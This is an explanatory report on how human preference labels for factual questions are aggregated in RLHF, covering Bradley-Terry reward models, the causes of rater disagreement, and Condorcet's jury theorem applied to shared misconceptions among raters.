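# Keeping or Collapsing Rater Disagreement in Factual Preference Labels

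## How rater judgments become a reward signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on human judgments of their answers. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a second model on those choices to score new answers, then adjust the language model until its answers score well. The method suits qualities like tact or usefulness because most people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

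The same judgments also cover questions of fact. A user asks who holds an office, or whether two medicines are safe together, and a rater (a person paid or recruited to judge model answers) must choose between a correct reply and an incorrect one. Raters disagree about such pairs. The usual practice is to keep the majority's choice and drop the rest, which trains the model towards the correct answer only when most raters chose it. Researchers have proposed several ways of keeping the disagreement instead. On a factual question, any of them might preserve correct minority judgments in the training signal, but it might also preserve one group's false belief.

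### From comparisons to a trained model

Most later systems follow the pattern set by OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The researchers started from GPT-3, a model that had learned only to continue text from the internet. They hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and trained the model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model answers to each prompt. Ranking K answers gives K(K−1)/2 pairs, so nine answers give 36 comparisons. Each comparison yields a preference label, which records that a rater judged one of two answers to the same prompt better than the other.

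The researchers trained a reward model on these labels. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. They built it from a language model by removing the final layer, which predicts the next word, and training the rest to output a score. In the last stage, the language model wrote answers to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. The researchers subtracted a penalty from the score for drifting too far from the imitation-trained model, because a reward model's scores are unreliable for text unlike anything the raters saw.

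*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) lists aggregation as a separate stage between collecting the judgments and fitting the reward model. When several raters have judged the same pair, the developer has to decide whether to train the reward model on a single winner or on the percentage of raters who chose each answer.

Newer methods change other parts of the pipeline. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the labels, but it does not solve the aggregation problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that DPO replaces an explicit reward with an implicit one and brings no theory of whose preferences count. Some developers have an AI system do the comparing. Others use automatic checkers, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, regard as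 a complement to human judgment because they work only where a program can verify the output, as in mathematics and code. The largest companies still use human labels. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says the company engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human preferences among the data used in later training.

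### The Bradley-Terry model

The standard way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength, and the chance that item 1 beats item 2 is the first strength divided by the sum of the two. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the reward model from this by writing each strength as e^r, where r is the reward:

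P(answer 1 preferred) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward difference. It equals one half when the two rewards are equal and approaches 1 as answer 1's reward rises further above answer 2's. Because only the difference matters, adding ten points to every answer's reward changes no prediction, and a reward of 3.2 is meaningful only in comparison with the other answer's reward.

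The formula also runs backwards. Write Δ for the reward gap r₁ − r₂ and p for the share of raters who prefer answer 1. Then p = 1/(1 + e^−Δ), which rearranges to e^−Δ = (1 − p)/p, and so

Δ = ln(p / (1 − p))

This quantity is the log odds of the preference.

| Share preferring answer 1 | Reward gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 75% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |
| 100% | no finite value |

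Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For a single pair, the average log-likelihood per rater is p·ln σ(Δ) + (1 − p)·ln(1 − σ(Δ)), where σ is the logistic function. Its slope with respect to Δ is p − σ(Δ), which is zero exactly when the predicted share, σ(Δ), equals the actual share, p. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise describes training as adjusting the win probabilities until they align with the human win rates in the data. The optimum is the same whether the developer enters the share as one number or each rater's vote as a separate row.

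Rounding makes a large difference. If the developer rounds p to 1, the slope stays positive at every value of Δ, so the fit keeps widening the gap until something else stops it, such as the end of training or opposite labels on similar pairs.

Real reward models can come close to the ideal. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that when reward models were trained only on helpfulness judgments, their predicted shares very closely matched the observed shares in comparisons held out from training. Such a reward predicts what raters will choose, so the truth of a response affects it only as far as it affects their choices.

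The last stage of training then magnifies the gap. Liu and colleagues show that the ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/τ) and rescales, where τ is the weight on the penalty for drifting. Training therefore multiplies the odds between two answers by e^(Δ/τ), which equals (p/(1 − p))^(1/τ). If 75% of raters preferred one answer, its odds over the other triple when τ is 1 and grow by a factor of 3^10, about 59,000, when τ is 0.1. So a moderate majority among raters can become a near-certainty in the model's output even if nobody rounded the labels. Practical algorithms only approximate this solution, but the effect is in the same direction.

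### Labels on questions of fact

A factual preference label records which of two answers was preferred when only one of them states something true. Liu and colleagues' running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. In it, models were asked who the president of South Africa was. The preferred answer named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, while another model answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018.

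The label on this pair favours the correct answer, but it does not show why the rater chose it. The rater may have known the name, or may have liked a fuller and more careful reply. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that raters may prefer a longer answer because it looks more helpful, and may reward confidence in an answer that is wrong. Either habit could lead a rater to choose the wrong answer in another pair. The Bradley-Terry model has no separate term for the rater's reason, so a vote based on knowledge and a vote based on style raise the reward by the same amount.

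Developers also do not always ask raters to establish the facts. Bai and colleagues told theirs that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and noticed that raters often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. Their reward model inherited a similar weakness. In one test, it compared two replies to a question about American presidential elections. The better reply admitted ignorance, while the worse one fluently explained that there are 270 electors in all and that a candidate needs at least 250. There are actually 538, and a candidate needs 270. The reward model scored the fluent reply far higher. The researchers had written that reply by hand, and they suggest that its unfamiliarity may explain the error, so the test is weak evidence of how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

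Rater judgments still carry information about truth. Ouyang and colleagues asked their raters to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data. Even so, the resulting model, InstructGPT, gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

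The hard cases are those where raters choose the false answer for a shared reason. A slip is one rater's misreading or wrong click. A misconception is a false belief that many people in a population or group share, so it moves many votes in the same direction. When it moves enough of them, the raters who chose the true answer are in the minority. Disagreement also has other sources, such as vague questions and differences of taste. A majority is a good guide to the truth only under certain conditions.

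### What aggregation discards

A majority label records only the answer that most raters chose. A soft label records the share of raters who chose each answer, as a number between 0 and 1. Under majority labelling, votes of 95 to 5 and 51 to 49 produce identical records. A soft label preserves the margin but not who voted which way. Without that information, a developer cannot tell whether the dissenters came mostly from one group, or whether they had been right on earlier questions that everyone else got wrong. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes aggregation as the step that determines which interpretations remain visible to the learning system.

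The standard formula implicitly assumes that all raters share one underlying preference mechanism, as Liu and colleagues note. On that assumption, a dissenting vote is random variation around a common opinion, so it seems harmless to lose the disagreement and any information about who dissented.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much disagreement aggregation hides, using the individual votes behind two datasets previously released only with aggregated labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. After setting aside pairs on which nobody felt strongly, the researchers found raters on opposite sides in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Errors in the answers, including made-up facts, played a part in 14% of the MultiPref disagreements and 24% of the HelpSteer2 disagreements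 they examined by hand. Length and format each played a part more often in both datasets. Factual disputes are thus a minority of the disagreement in general-purpose data, and a method that does well on the whole dataset may owe little of its success to how it handles them.

Developers normally train reward models on such data by taking the majority vote. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way favoured one answer about as decisively on split pairs as on agreed ones. The same was true when the researchers trained on every individual vote, so keeping the votes does not guarantee that the scores will reflect the disagreement. The arithmetic above implies that separate votes should produce a small gap on a closely split pair, but it applies to each pair in isolation. A reward model has only a handful of votes per pair and must generalise across thousands of prompts.

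Preference datasets often contain no record of rater disagreement. To reduce costs, Ouyang and colleagues collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons, though their raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues let raters state how strongly they preferred an answer, used this to exclude the weakest preferences, and then treated every remaining comparison as a win of equal weight. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, observe that the major public preference datasets have either one rater per pair or one consensus label. HelpSteer2 is a partial exception because its makers first published only average scores but later added the individual ratings. The experiments in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two judgments per answer, but they drew on one source in which most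 comparisons had a single rater and only a small subset had several.

Collecting only one rater's judgment per pair collapses any disagreement at that stage. The label is one draw from the range of opinion among the raters, and no later method can recover the judgments that the other raters would have given.

### A two-question example

In this invented example, a developer recruits 100 raters, 70 from group A and 30 from group B. The groups could be two countries or two generations. Each rater sees two factual questions and, for each, chooses between a true answer and a false one. The two answers match in length and tone, so the choice depends only on what the rater believes.

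On question 1, 30% of group A and 80% of group B choose the true answer. On question 2, the figures are 70% and 20%.

| | Group A, votes for the true answer | Group B, votes for the true answer | All 100 raters | Majority label favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 21 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 45 | the false answer |
| Question 2 | 49 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 55 | the true answer |

Each group has a misconception on one of the questions. On question 1, 49 members of group A and 6 of group B choose the false answer, outvoting the 45 raters who choose the correct one. Group A's misconception prevails because the group is large, even though 21 of the 45 correct raters also belong to it. On question 2, 24 of the 30 raters in group B hold the misconception, but group A is large enough to outvote them.

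Majority voting therefore gives the reward model one false label and one true label, with equal weight. It discards 45 dissenting votes on each question. Those votes were right on question 1 and wrong on question 2, but a developer who sees only the final labels cannot tell which label is false.

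## What disagreement about a factual answer can mean

In the two-question example, every vote for a false answer came from a false belief by assumption, but this may not be true of real preference labels. A split of 55 to 45 could come from a misconception, a badly worded question, or a hundred people guessing. If the question is badly worded, someone has to rewrite it, whereas with a misconception someone has to look up the answer.

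### Six causes of a split vote

Researchers have proposed several lists of reasons why raters disagree. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) reviews one that separates sloppy work, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) draws on 132 publications and ten interviews to identify five sources of annotation problems: error (the rater did not follow the instructions), ambiguity (the instructions do not settle the label), impossibility (the material does not contain the answer), subjectivity (the label depends on the rater's values or beliefs) and identity (the wrong kind of rater did the work).

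Neither list has a separate entry for false beliefs that many people share. Under Harvey and colleagues' definitions, such beliefs would fall under subjectivity, for which they suggest clearer instructions or better categories. Clearer instructions will not correct a rater's mistaken belief about who holds an office. For factual questions, it is more useful to distinguish six causes of disagreement.

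| Cause | What lies behind the split | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Careless slip | A rater misreads an answer or clicks the wrong button | The rater withdraws the vote on seeing it again |
| Ambiguous question | Raters answer different questions, and each may be right about their own | The split disappears when someone rewords the question |
| Unequal knowledge | Some raters know the answer and the rest guess | The guessers report low confidence and change their votes when they see evidence |
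| Shared misconception | Many raters sincerely believe the same false thing | Outside evidence contradicts them, though they repeat the vote with confidence |
| Style or values | Both answers are true, and raters prefer different things in them | The split shrinks when the answers match in length, tone and detail |
| No opinion | Raters have no view and answer because the task demands it | The same rater gives different verdicts on an identical pair |

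The causes overlap. A rater who guesses for lack of knowledge also has no opinion, so those two rows differ mostly in the rest of the panel. When knowledge is unequal, some of the votes carry real information.

Strictly speaking, a preference between two true answers is not a factual preference label, but developers rarely separate out such pairs in advance. Style also affects votes when one answer is false. In one experiment in *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024), 80 participants completed 400 surveys comparing a false answer with a true but uninformative one, and they preferred the false answer in 68% of the surveys. Those who chose the true answer did somewhat better on a separate knowledge question, but the difference was not statistically significant. A vote for a false answer is therefore weak evidence that the rater believes it.

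### Three hard cases

*Hidden Consensus* uses the question of when Malaysia became independent to show how two answers can both be defensible. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia, which then also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, was formed in 1963. If most raters from the peninsula chose 1957 and most from Sabah chose 1963, the votes would look just like those produced by a regional misconception. A developer could distinguish the two cases by asking when the Federation of Malaya became independent. If the split vanishes, the raters had been answering different questions, but if a large group still chooses 1963, that group is wrong about the date.

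Raters can sometimes tell whether they disagree because someone made an error or because more than one answer is correct. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic comments, had its raters review their disagreements and mark those where the other labels were equally correct. The raters had originally given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After the researchers corrected the errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, raters agreed on at least 72% of comments for every question. Several toxicity labels can apply to the same comment, but two different dates for an event are less likely to both be correct, unless the wording could refer to two events.

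A harder case is a claim that sounds factual but contains a value-laden term. Suppose a user asks whether a city's tap water is safe. One answer says yes, because the lead in it is below the legal limit. The other says no, because there is measurable lead in it. Raters could agree on the measurement, the limit and the medical evidence and still split, because whether the water is "safe" also depends on how much risk is acceptable. Replacing the word with a measurable test, such as whether the water meets the legal limit, would remove that part of the dispute. The original question is still partly factual, though, because a rater's mistaken belief that lead is harmless can also affect their vote on safety. The same split can therefore reflect both a disagreement about values and a factual mistake.

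*FECT* (2025) found something similar when raters checked claims about customer service calls. Raters could agree on a claim even when the transcript only implied the evidence for it. They disagreed about claims on customers' feelings, or on how two things were related, when the transcript lacked firm evidence for them. For example, one customer was happy with a new plan's coverage, and some raters took this as proof that the customer had chosen the plan for its coverage, which requires an assumption about motive.

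The PRISM dataset's question about South Africa's president has one true answer, but disagreement about it is difficult to diagnose. Suppose 40 of 100 raters prefer "Jacob Zuma". Some of them may have stopped following South African politics before he left office in 2018. If many people in a group did so, their belief is a misconception even though it used to be true. Others may never have known the answer and picked the name they recognised. A few may prefer a short answer to one that also advises checking a recent source.

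Showing every rater an up-to-date source would change the guessers' votes, and probably those of the people with outdated beliefs, but not the votes based on length. Some evidence suggests that shared sources produce agreement. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), two extra raters relabelled 50 claims using the passages behind the original judgments, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of the claims. The researchers did not run the same test without the passages, so we can't tell how much the passages helped. Finding evidence is also expensive. Verifying a claim from scratch cost about $7.50.

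The source would not show which raters had been guessing, so a developer would have to ask about their confidence beforehand. The Loop's *Why we need to rethink what we know about public views on immigration* describes a survey that counted a wrong answer given with high confidence as a genuine misperception and one given with low confidence as a bad guess. Most of the wrong answers were guesses. Asking about confidence separates two kinds of wrong vote that look identical in a preference dataset, but it does so imperfectly, since people can be confident in something they have just worked out from a mistaken assumption.

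### What raters disagree about in practice

Zhang and colleagues provide the most detailed count of why raters disagree in preference data, based on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They developed a taxonomy of ten causes in four classes from 100 disagreements in each dataset. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new disagreements from each dataset, with moderate agreement on the causes (a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 and 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

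| Class | Category | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| | Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| | One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Made-up facts, broken output and other errors | 14% | 24% |

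The columns add up to 161% and 162% because one disagreement can have several causes. By the researchers' count, factors such as length, complexity and different readings of an underspecified prompt influenced over 75% of disagreements.

The last row counts pairs with errors in the answers, which some raters missed or considered less serious than others did. Xu and colleagues take the study to show that pure rater error explains fewer than 25% of disagreements, which is probably right, but the row is not a count of raters' mistakes. In one example, a user asks for an efficient way to find a generator of a multiplicative group, a problem in number theory. One answer recommends Pollard's rho algorithm, which factors numbers, and the other recommends the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists primes. Neither method finds a generator. A rater who chose either answer might have been careless, or might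 have known too little mathematics to notice. The row therefore contains most of the factual disputes but mixes several of the causes that matter for factual labels.

MultiPref's raters also compared the answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) applied a simple rule to these scores: an answer wins if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. They looked at 2,707 verdicts for which the rule produced a winner both from the rater's own scores and from the average of the other three raters' scores. The winner differed from the rater's verdict in 0.6% of cases when the rule used the rater's own scores, and in 28.8% when it used the other raters' scores. So raters often differ in what they see in the answers, and not only in how much weight they give to each quality. However, the rule picks no winner when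 the criteria conflict, which is where differences in weighting would matter most, and a rater who has already picked a favourite may score it higher on everything.

Lack of expertise cannot fully explain why raters disagree. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts rated each MultiPref pair, and Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time. On the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers did too, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Pooling the votes in those cases would produce a 2–2 tie, the same total as if each group had split evenly. In most MultiPref pairs, the choice depends on something other than truth, so these figures do not show how often experts disagree about facts.

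Standard reward models, which give each answer a single score, do not distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones. When Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry model on MultiPref's majority labels, it gave its favoured answer an average win probability of 79% on pairs where no rater opposed the majority and 80% on pairs where at least one did. Training on every vote lowered these figures to 67% and 66%, but still did not separate the two kinds of pair. The researchers also tested whether a small reward gap could identify contested pairs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the two models scored 0.46 and 0.44. A model trained to predict a spread of rewards for each answer did better, at 0.62. A developer who has kept only single scores therefore cannot tell that a factual answer was disputed, and even a predicted spread does not show why raters disagreed.

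### Asking raters to defend their labels

Asking raters is a more direct way to find out why they disagree. In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) built a dataset, VariErr, to separate mistakes from disagreements in which each side has a valid reason. Their task was natural language inference, in which a rater reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither.

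Four raters labelled 500 items and could give an item more than one label. They wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label, 1,933 in total. At least a month later, the same raters read all the explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense for its label, making 7,732 judgments. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the raters who had given it still accepted their own explanation for it.

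One item shows the reason for relying on the rater's own second judgment. Its first sentence said that the price of a newspaper insert "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and its second said that inserts can cost as much as $5. One rater had marked this as a contradiction because the text gives the price as 5 or 6 cents, not $5. On second reading the rater rejected that explanation, presumably because a minimum price doesn't limit the maximum. Two of the other three raters accepted it, so a vote among them would have kept a label that the original rater had withdrawn.

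The procedure reduced 878 distinct labels to 749, and 37.6% of items contained at least one error. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), rose from 0.35 to 0.50. It rose to 0.69 when the researchers kept only the explanations that at least two of the other three raters accepted. Items still had 1.5 labels on average after the errors were removed, so much of the disagreement remained. The researchers drew the items from a collection already known for disagreement, so the error rate may differ elsewhere.

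Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether they could have found the errors from vote counts, without explanations. They ranked the labels by how many of the four trained raters had chosen each one. Of the 100 labels with the fewest votes, 42 were errors, compared with about 15 expected from random selection. A low vote count is therefore a useful hint, though most of those 100 labels were sound. When they ranked the labels by votes from 100 crowdworkers instead, the bottom 100 included only 35 errors.

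For factual preference labels, this method should catch slips well. It should also catch some ignorance, because a rater who guessed can learn from the other raters' explanations. It would do worse with misconceptions. In language inference, the evidence is on the page, so a careful second reading can correct the rater. But someone who believes that Zuma is still president will accept the explanation "Zuma is the president" again when they reread it a month later. The VariErr definition would therefore count that label as legitimate variation, not an error. If most of the other raters share the belief, they will approve the explanation too. The written explanation still helps, because it states a claim that somebody can check.

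### Votes with no opinion behind them

Political scientists have known since the 1960s that people answer survey questions even when they have no view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that the same thing happens in preference data. They distinguish four kinds of response. A non-attitude has no preference behind it. Raters form a constructed preference on the spot, so it changes with the wording or context. A measurement artifact comes from confusion about the task, and a genuine preference is stable.

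They rely mainly on repeated ratings. In PRISM, they looked for raters who had scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once and found 44 cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These proportions apply only to scores already found to be unstable, and the classification depended partly on whether the content gave a rater anything to have a preference about.

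Ghafouri and colleagues then examined PluriHarms, in which raters scored how harmful prompts were. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority label changed for 18.6% of prompts. That figure does not transfer to factual preference labels, because the raters were judging harm, and it does not show that the new labels were better. The more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so removing the others made the panel stricter as well as more consistent. The researchers leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

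Their proposed remedy would need to change for factual questions. They recommend excluding or downweighting non-attitudes, and training on genuine preferences with methods that preserve a range of views. Their tests identify a genuine preference by its stability, but misconceptions are stable too. A rater who holds one will choose the same false answer next month, under a different wording, and with the two answers in reverse order. On a factual question, the tests would therefore remove raters who were guessing and keep those who were confidently wrong. The researchers acknowledge the related problem that consistency tests cannot detect a rater who always misunderstands a criterion in the same way.

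Developers seldom have data on whether raters agree with their own earlier labels. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research, of which 56 reported checking this.

### What a vote share can reveal

Some simple algebra shows how much information is missing from a vote share. Let k be the fraction of raters who know the true answer and m the fraction who hold the misconception, and suppose that everyone else guesses with even odds. The expected share of votes for the true answer is

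s = k + (1 − k − m)/2 = 1/2 + (k − m)/2

The result depends only on the difference between k and m, so very different panels can produce the 45% that the true answer received on question 1.

| Know the answer | Hold the misconception | Guess | Expected share for the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 55% | 0% | 45% |
| 20% | 30% | 50% | 45% |
| 0% | 10% | 90% | 45% |

Accidental rating errors and a preference for one answer's style would each add another unknown. An ambiguous question could produce the same 45% even if no rater was mistaken.

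With enough votes, the vote share can rule out some explanations. If all 100 raters knew the answer and each had a 5% chance of choosing wrongly by mistake, the true answer would get about 95 votes, so a result of 45 would need another explanation. A vote of 95 to 5 could not plausibly come from 100 people guessing independently. Preference datasets have far smaller panels. Four raters who all guess will agree unanimously one time in eight and split 3–1 half the time. Four raters who all know the answer, with the same 5% error rate, will split 3–1 about 17% of the time, so a single 3–1 vote is very weak evidence of whether the raters knew the answer or guessed.

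Knowing who cast each vote helps, but it isn't enough to determine whether the winning answer is true. In the two-question example, the winning answer to each question gets 49 votes from group A and 6 from group B, but it is false on question 1 and true on question 2. A developer couldn't detect this difference from the votes on those two questions. Detecting it requires other information, such as a source that settles the question or, for methods that estimate rater reliability, the same raters' votes on many other questions.

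## When a majority of raters finds the truth

The mathematical justification for majority voting dates from 1785, when the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published a theorem giving conditions under which a group's majority is right more often than any one of its members. Those conditions explain why majority labels work on many factual questions and why the majority is wrong on question 1 of the two-question example.

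### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem concerns a vote between two options, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its two assumptions:

- Independence: whether one person votes correctly has no bearing on the chance that anyone else does.
- Competence: everyone has the same probability p of voting correctly, and p is greater than one half.

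If both hold, the probability that the majority is correct rises with the size of the group and approaches 1. (Group sizes are odd, to avoid ties.)

Take 11 raters. The majority is right when at least six of them are, so we add up the probabilities of exactly 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11 correct votes:

P(majority correct) = Σ C(11, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(11−k), for k from 6 to 11

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of 11. When p is 0.6, the six terms are about 0.221, 0.236, 0.177, 0.089, 0.027 and 0.004, which add up to 0.75. When p is 0.4, the total is 0.25, because raters who are wrong 60% of the time produce a wrong majority with probability 0.75.

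| Number of raters | Majority correct if each rater is 60% accurate | Majority correct if each rater is 40% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

So a larger panel amplifies whichever tendency its members already have.

The 75% is an average over all the votes that 11 raters might produce. The probability that a particular majority is correct depends on its margin. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) shows that if both answers were equally likely at the outset, a majority that leads by d votes is correct with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d). With 60% accurate raters (p = 0.6), an 11–0 majority is correct 99% of the time, but a 6–5 majority is correct only 60% of the time, the same as a single rater.

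The same formula can mislead badly when its assumptions are wrong. In the two-question example, the winning answer led by 55 votes to 45 on both questions. If the 100 raters had been independent and 60% accurate, a ten-vote lead would make the majority correct with 98% probability. A developer who relied on the theorem would therefore be 98% confident in both labels, even though one of them is false.

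### How a shared misconception breaks both assumptions

The competence assumption fails on question 1. Suppose a developer recruits from a large population with the same mix of groups A and B, so that each new rater has a 45% chance of choosing the true answer. Larger panels would then be more likely to produce the false label. The majority would be right 37% of the time with 11 raters, about 16% with 101, and less than 0.1% with 1,001.

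Independence also fails, though this only shows up across many questions. Raters who vote in private and never talk to each other can still make the same mistake if they learned from the same textbook or followed the same news, because their votes have a common cause. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, describe an observer who knows that a defendant is guilty and learns that ten jurors have voted "not guilty". The observer would infer that the evidence in court was misleading and would expect the eleventh juror to vote the same way. Under Condorcet's assumption, an observer who already knows the truth should learn nothing about the eleventh vote from the first ten.

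Dietrich and List consider jurors who all see the same evidence. They prove that if each juror is better than chance at interpreting it, then as jurors are added, the probability of a correct majority converges to the probability that the evidence is not misleading, rather than to 1. Adding jurors therefore corrects only individual misreadings of the evidence. For raters, the counterpart of misleading evidence is any source from which a whole group learned something false.

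The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a fundamental tension between the theorem's assumptions of independence and competence, and concludes that the two almost never hold together. If the theorem is applied to a single question that invites a misconception, the votes may well be independent, but most raters are likely to be wrong. Averaged over many questions, raters may well be right more often than not, but their errors come in clusters, so the votes are not independent.

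Suppose each rater is 70% accurate on three quarters of questions, but a misconception lowers this to 30% on the remaining quarter. Average accuracy is 60%, as in the table above. The majority of 11 raters is right 71% of the time instead of 75%. But as the panel grows, its accuracy levels off at 75% instead of approaching 100%, because a very large panel gets all of the ordinary questions right and all of the misconception questions wrong.

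### Correlated errors and the effective number of raters

Statisticians often express this loss as an effective number of raters. If ρ is the average correlation between two raters' errors, n raters are worth

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The formula comes from asking how many independent raters would produce a vote share that varies as much from question to question. As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a thousand-member committee with a correlation of 0.1, whose vote share is no steadier than that of about ten independent voters.

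In the invented case above, the correlation is 0.125. Eleven raters are then equivalent to 4.9 independent ones, 101 raters are equivalent to 7.5, and no panel is equivalent to more than 8.

*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) demonstrates a limitation of the effective number with a different pattern of errors. Suppose that on 12.5% of questions all raters copy a single vote, which is right 60% of the time, and that on the rest they vote independently with 60% accuracy. The average accuracy and the correlation are the same as before. But a very large panel would now be right 95% of the time, compared with 75% in the case of misconceptions, because it fails only when the copied vote is wrong. A developer therefore can't infer how often the majority is wrong from the average correlation between raters, because the majority's error rate depends on whether the raters' errors are concentrated on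 particular questions.

Errors can also offset one another. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) credits the political scientist Krishna Ladha with showing that combining groups that tend to err on different questions can raise the majority's accuracy, even if some voters are poorly informed. This is a reason to recruit raters from groups with different misconceptions.

Replacing people with AI systems does not remove the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied the formula to nine AI judges from seven model families and found them worth about two independent votes. The researchers counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 human raters, so any mistake by that majority would have counted as the right answer.

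### When majority vote is the best rule

Even when majority voting is imperfect, there may be no better way to combine the same votes. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2026) works out when this is so by comparing majority voting with an ideal rule that uses the raters' true error rates and how common each answer is. For a question with two possible labels and raters who all share one error rate below 50%, the majority always matches the ideal rule if and only if the probability of each label being the true one is higher than that error rate.

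Suppose raters err 30% of the time and only 20% of items belong in the rarer category. A 2–1 vote for that category multiplies its odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, but the odds were 4 to 1 against it before the vote, so the more common category is still the better guess. In a simulation with these numbers, the majority was right 78.6% of the time and the ideal rule 84.1%. If raters erred only 10% of the time, the same 2–1 vote would multiply the odds by 9, and the majority's choice would be the better guess.

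Preference labels should normally satisfy this condition. If the developer shuffles the order of the two answers, each position holds the true answer half the time, which is more than any error rate below 50%. On a real dataset with balanced categories and 20 labels per item, Purificato and colleagues found that the majority and their estimate of the ideal rule both reached 94.2%. On another dataset, where 78% of items fell into one category and raters were barely better than chance, the majority reached 74.0% and the ideal rule 78.4%.

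"Optimal" here requires raters to be about equally reliable and to do better than chance. On the D-Product dataset, the majority and the ideal rule both scored 90.5%, but a method that estimated each rater's reliability separately scored 94.0%. A widespread misconception violates the second condition. Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2024) note in *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* that when most voters are misinformed, no method that only aggregates their opinions can recover the truth. They use the "surprisingly popular" rule, for which people also predict how others will vote.

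### How closely lay crowds match fact-checkers

The theory leaves open how often ordinary people are right about real factual claims. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had selected, partly because they seemed likely to be misleading. The researchers recruited 1,128 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each participant read the headline and opening sentence of 20 articles and rated them on seven scales related to accuracy. Half also saw the publisher's name. Three professional fact-checkers separately researched every article.

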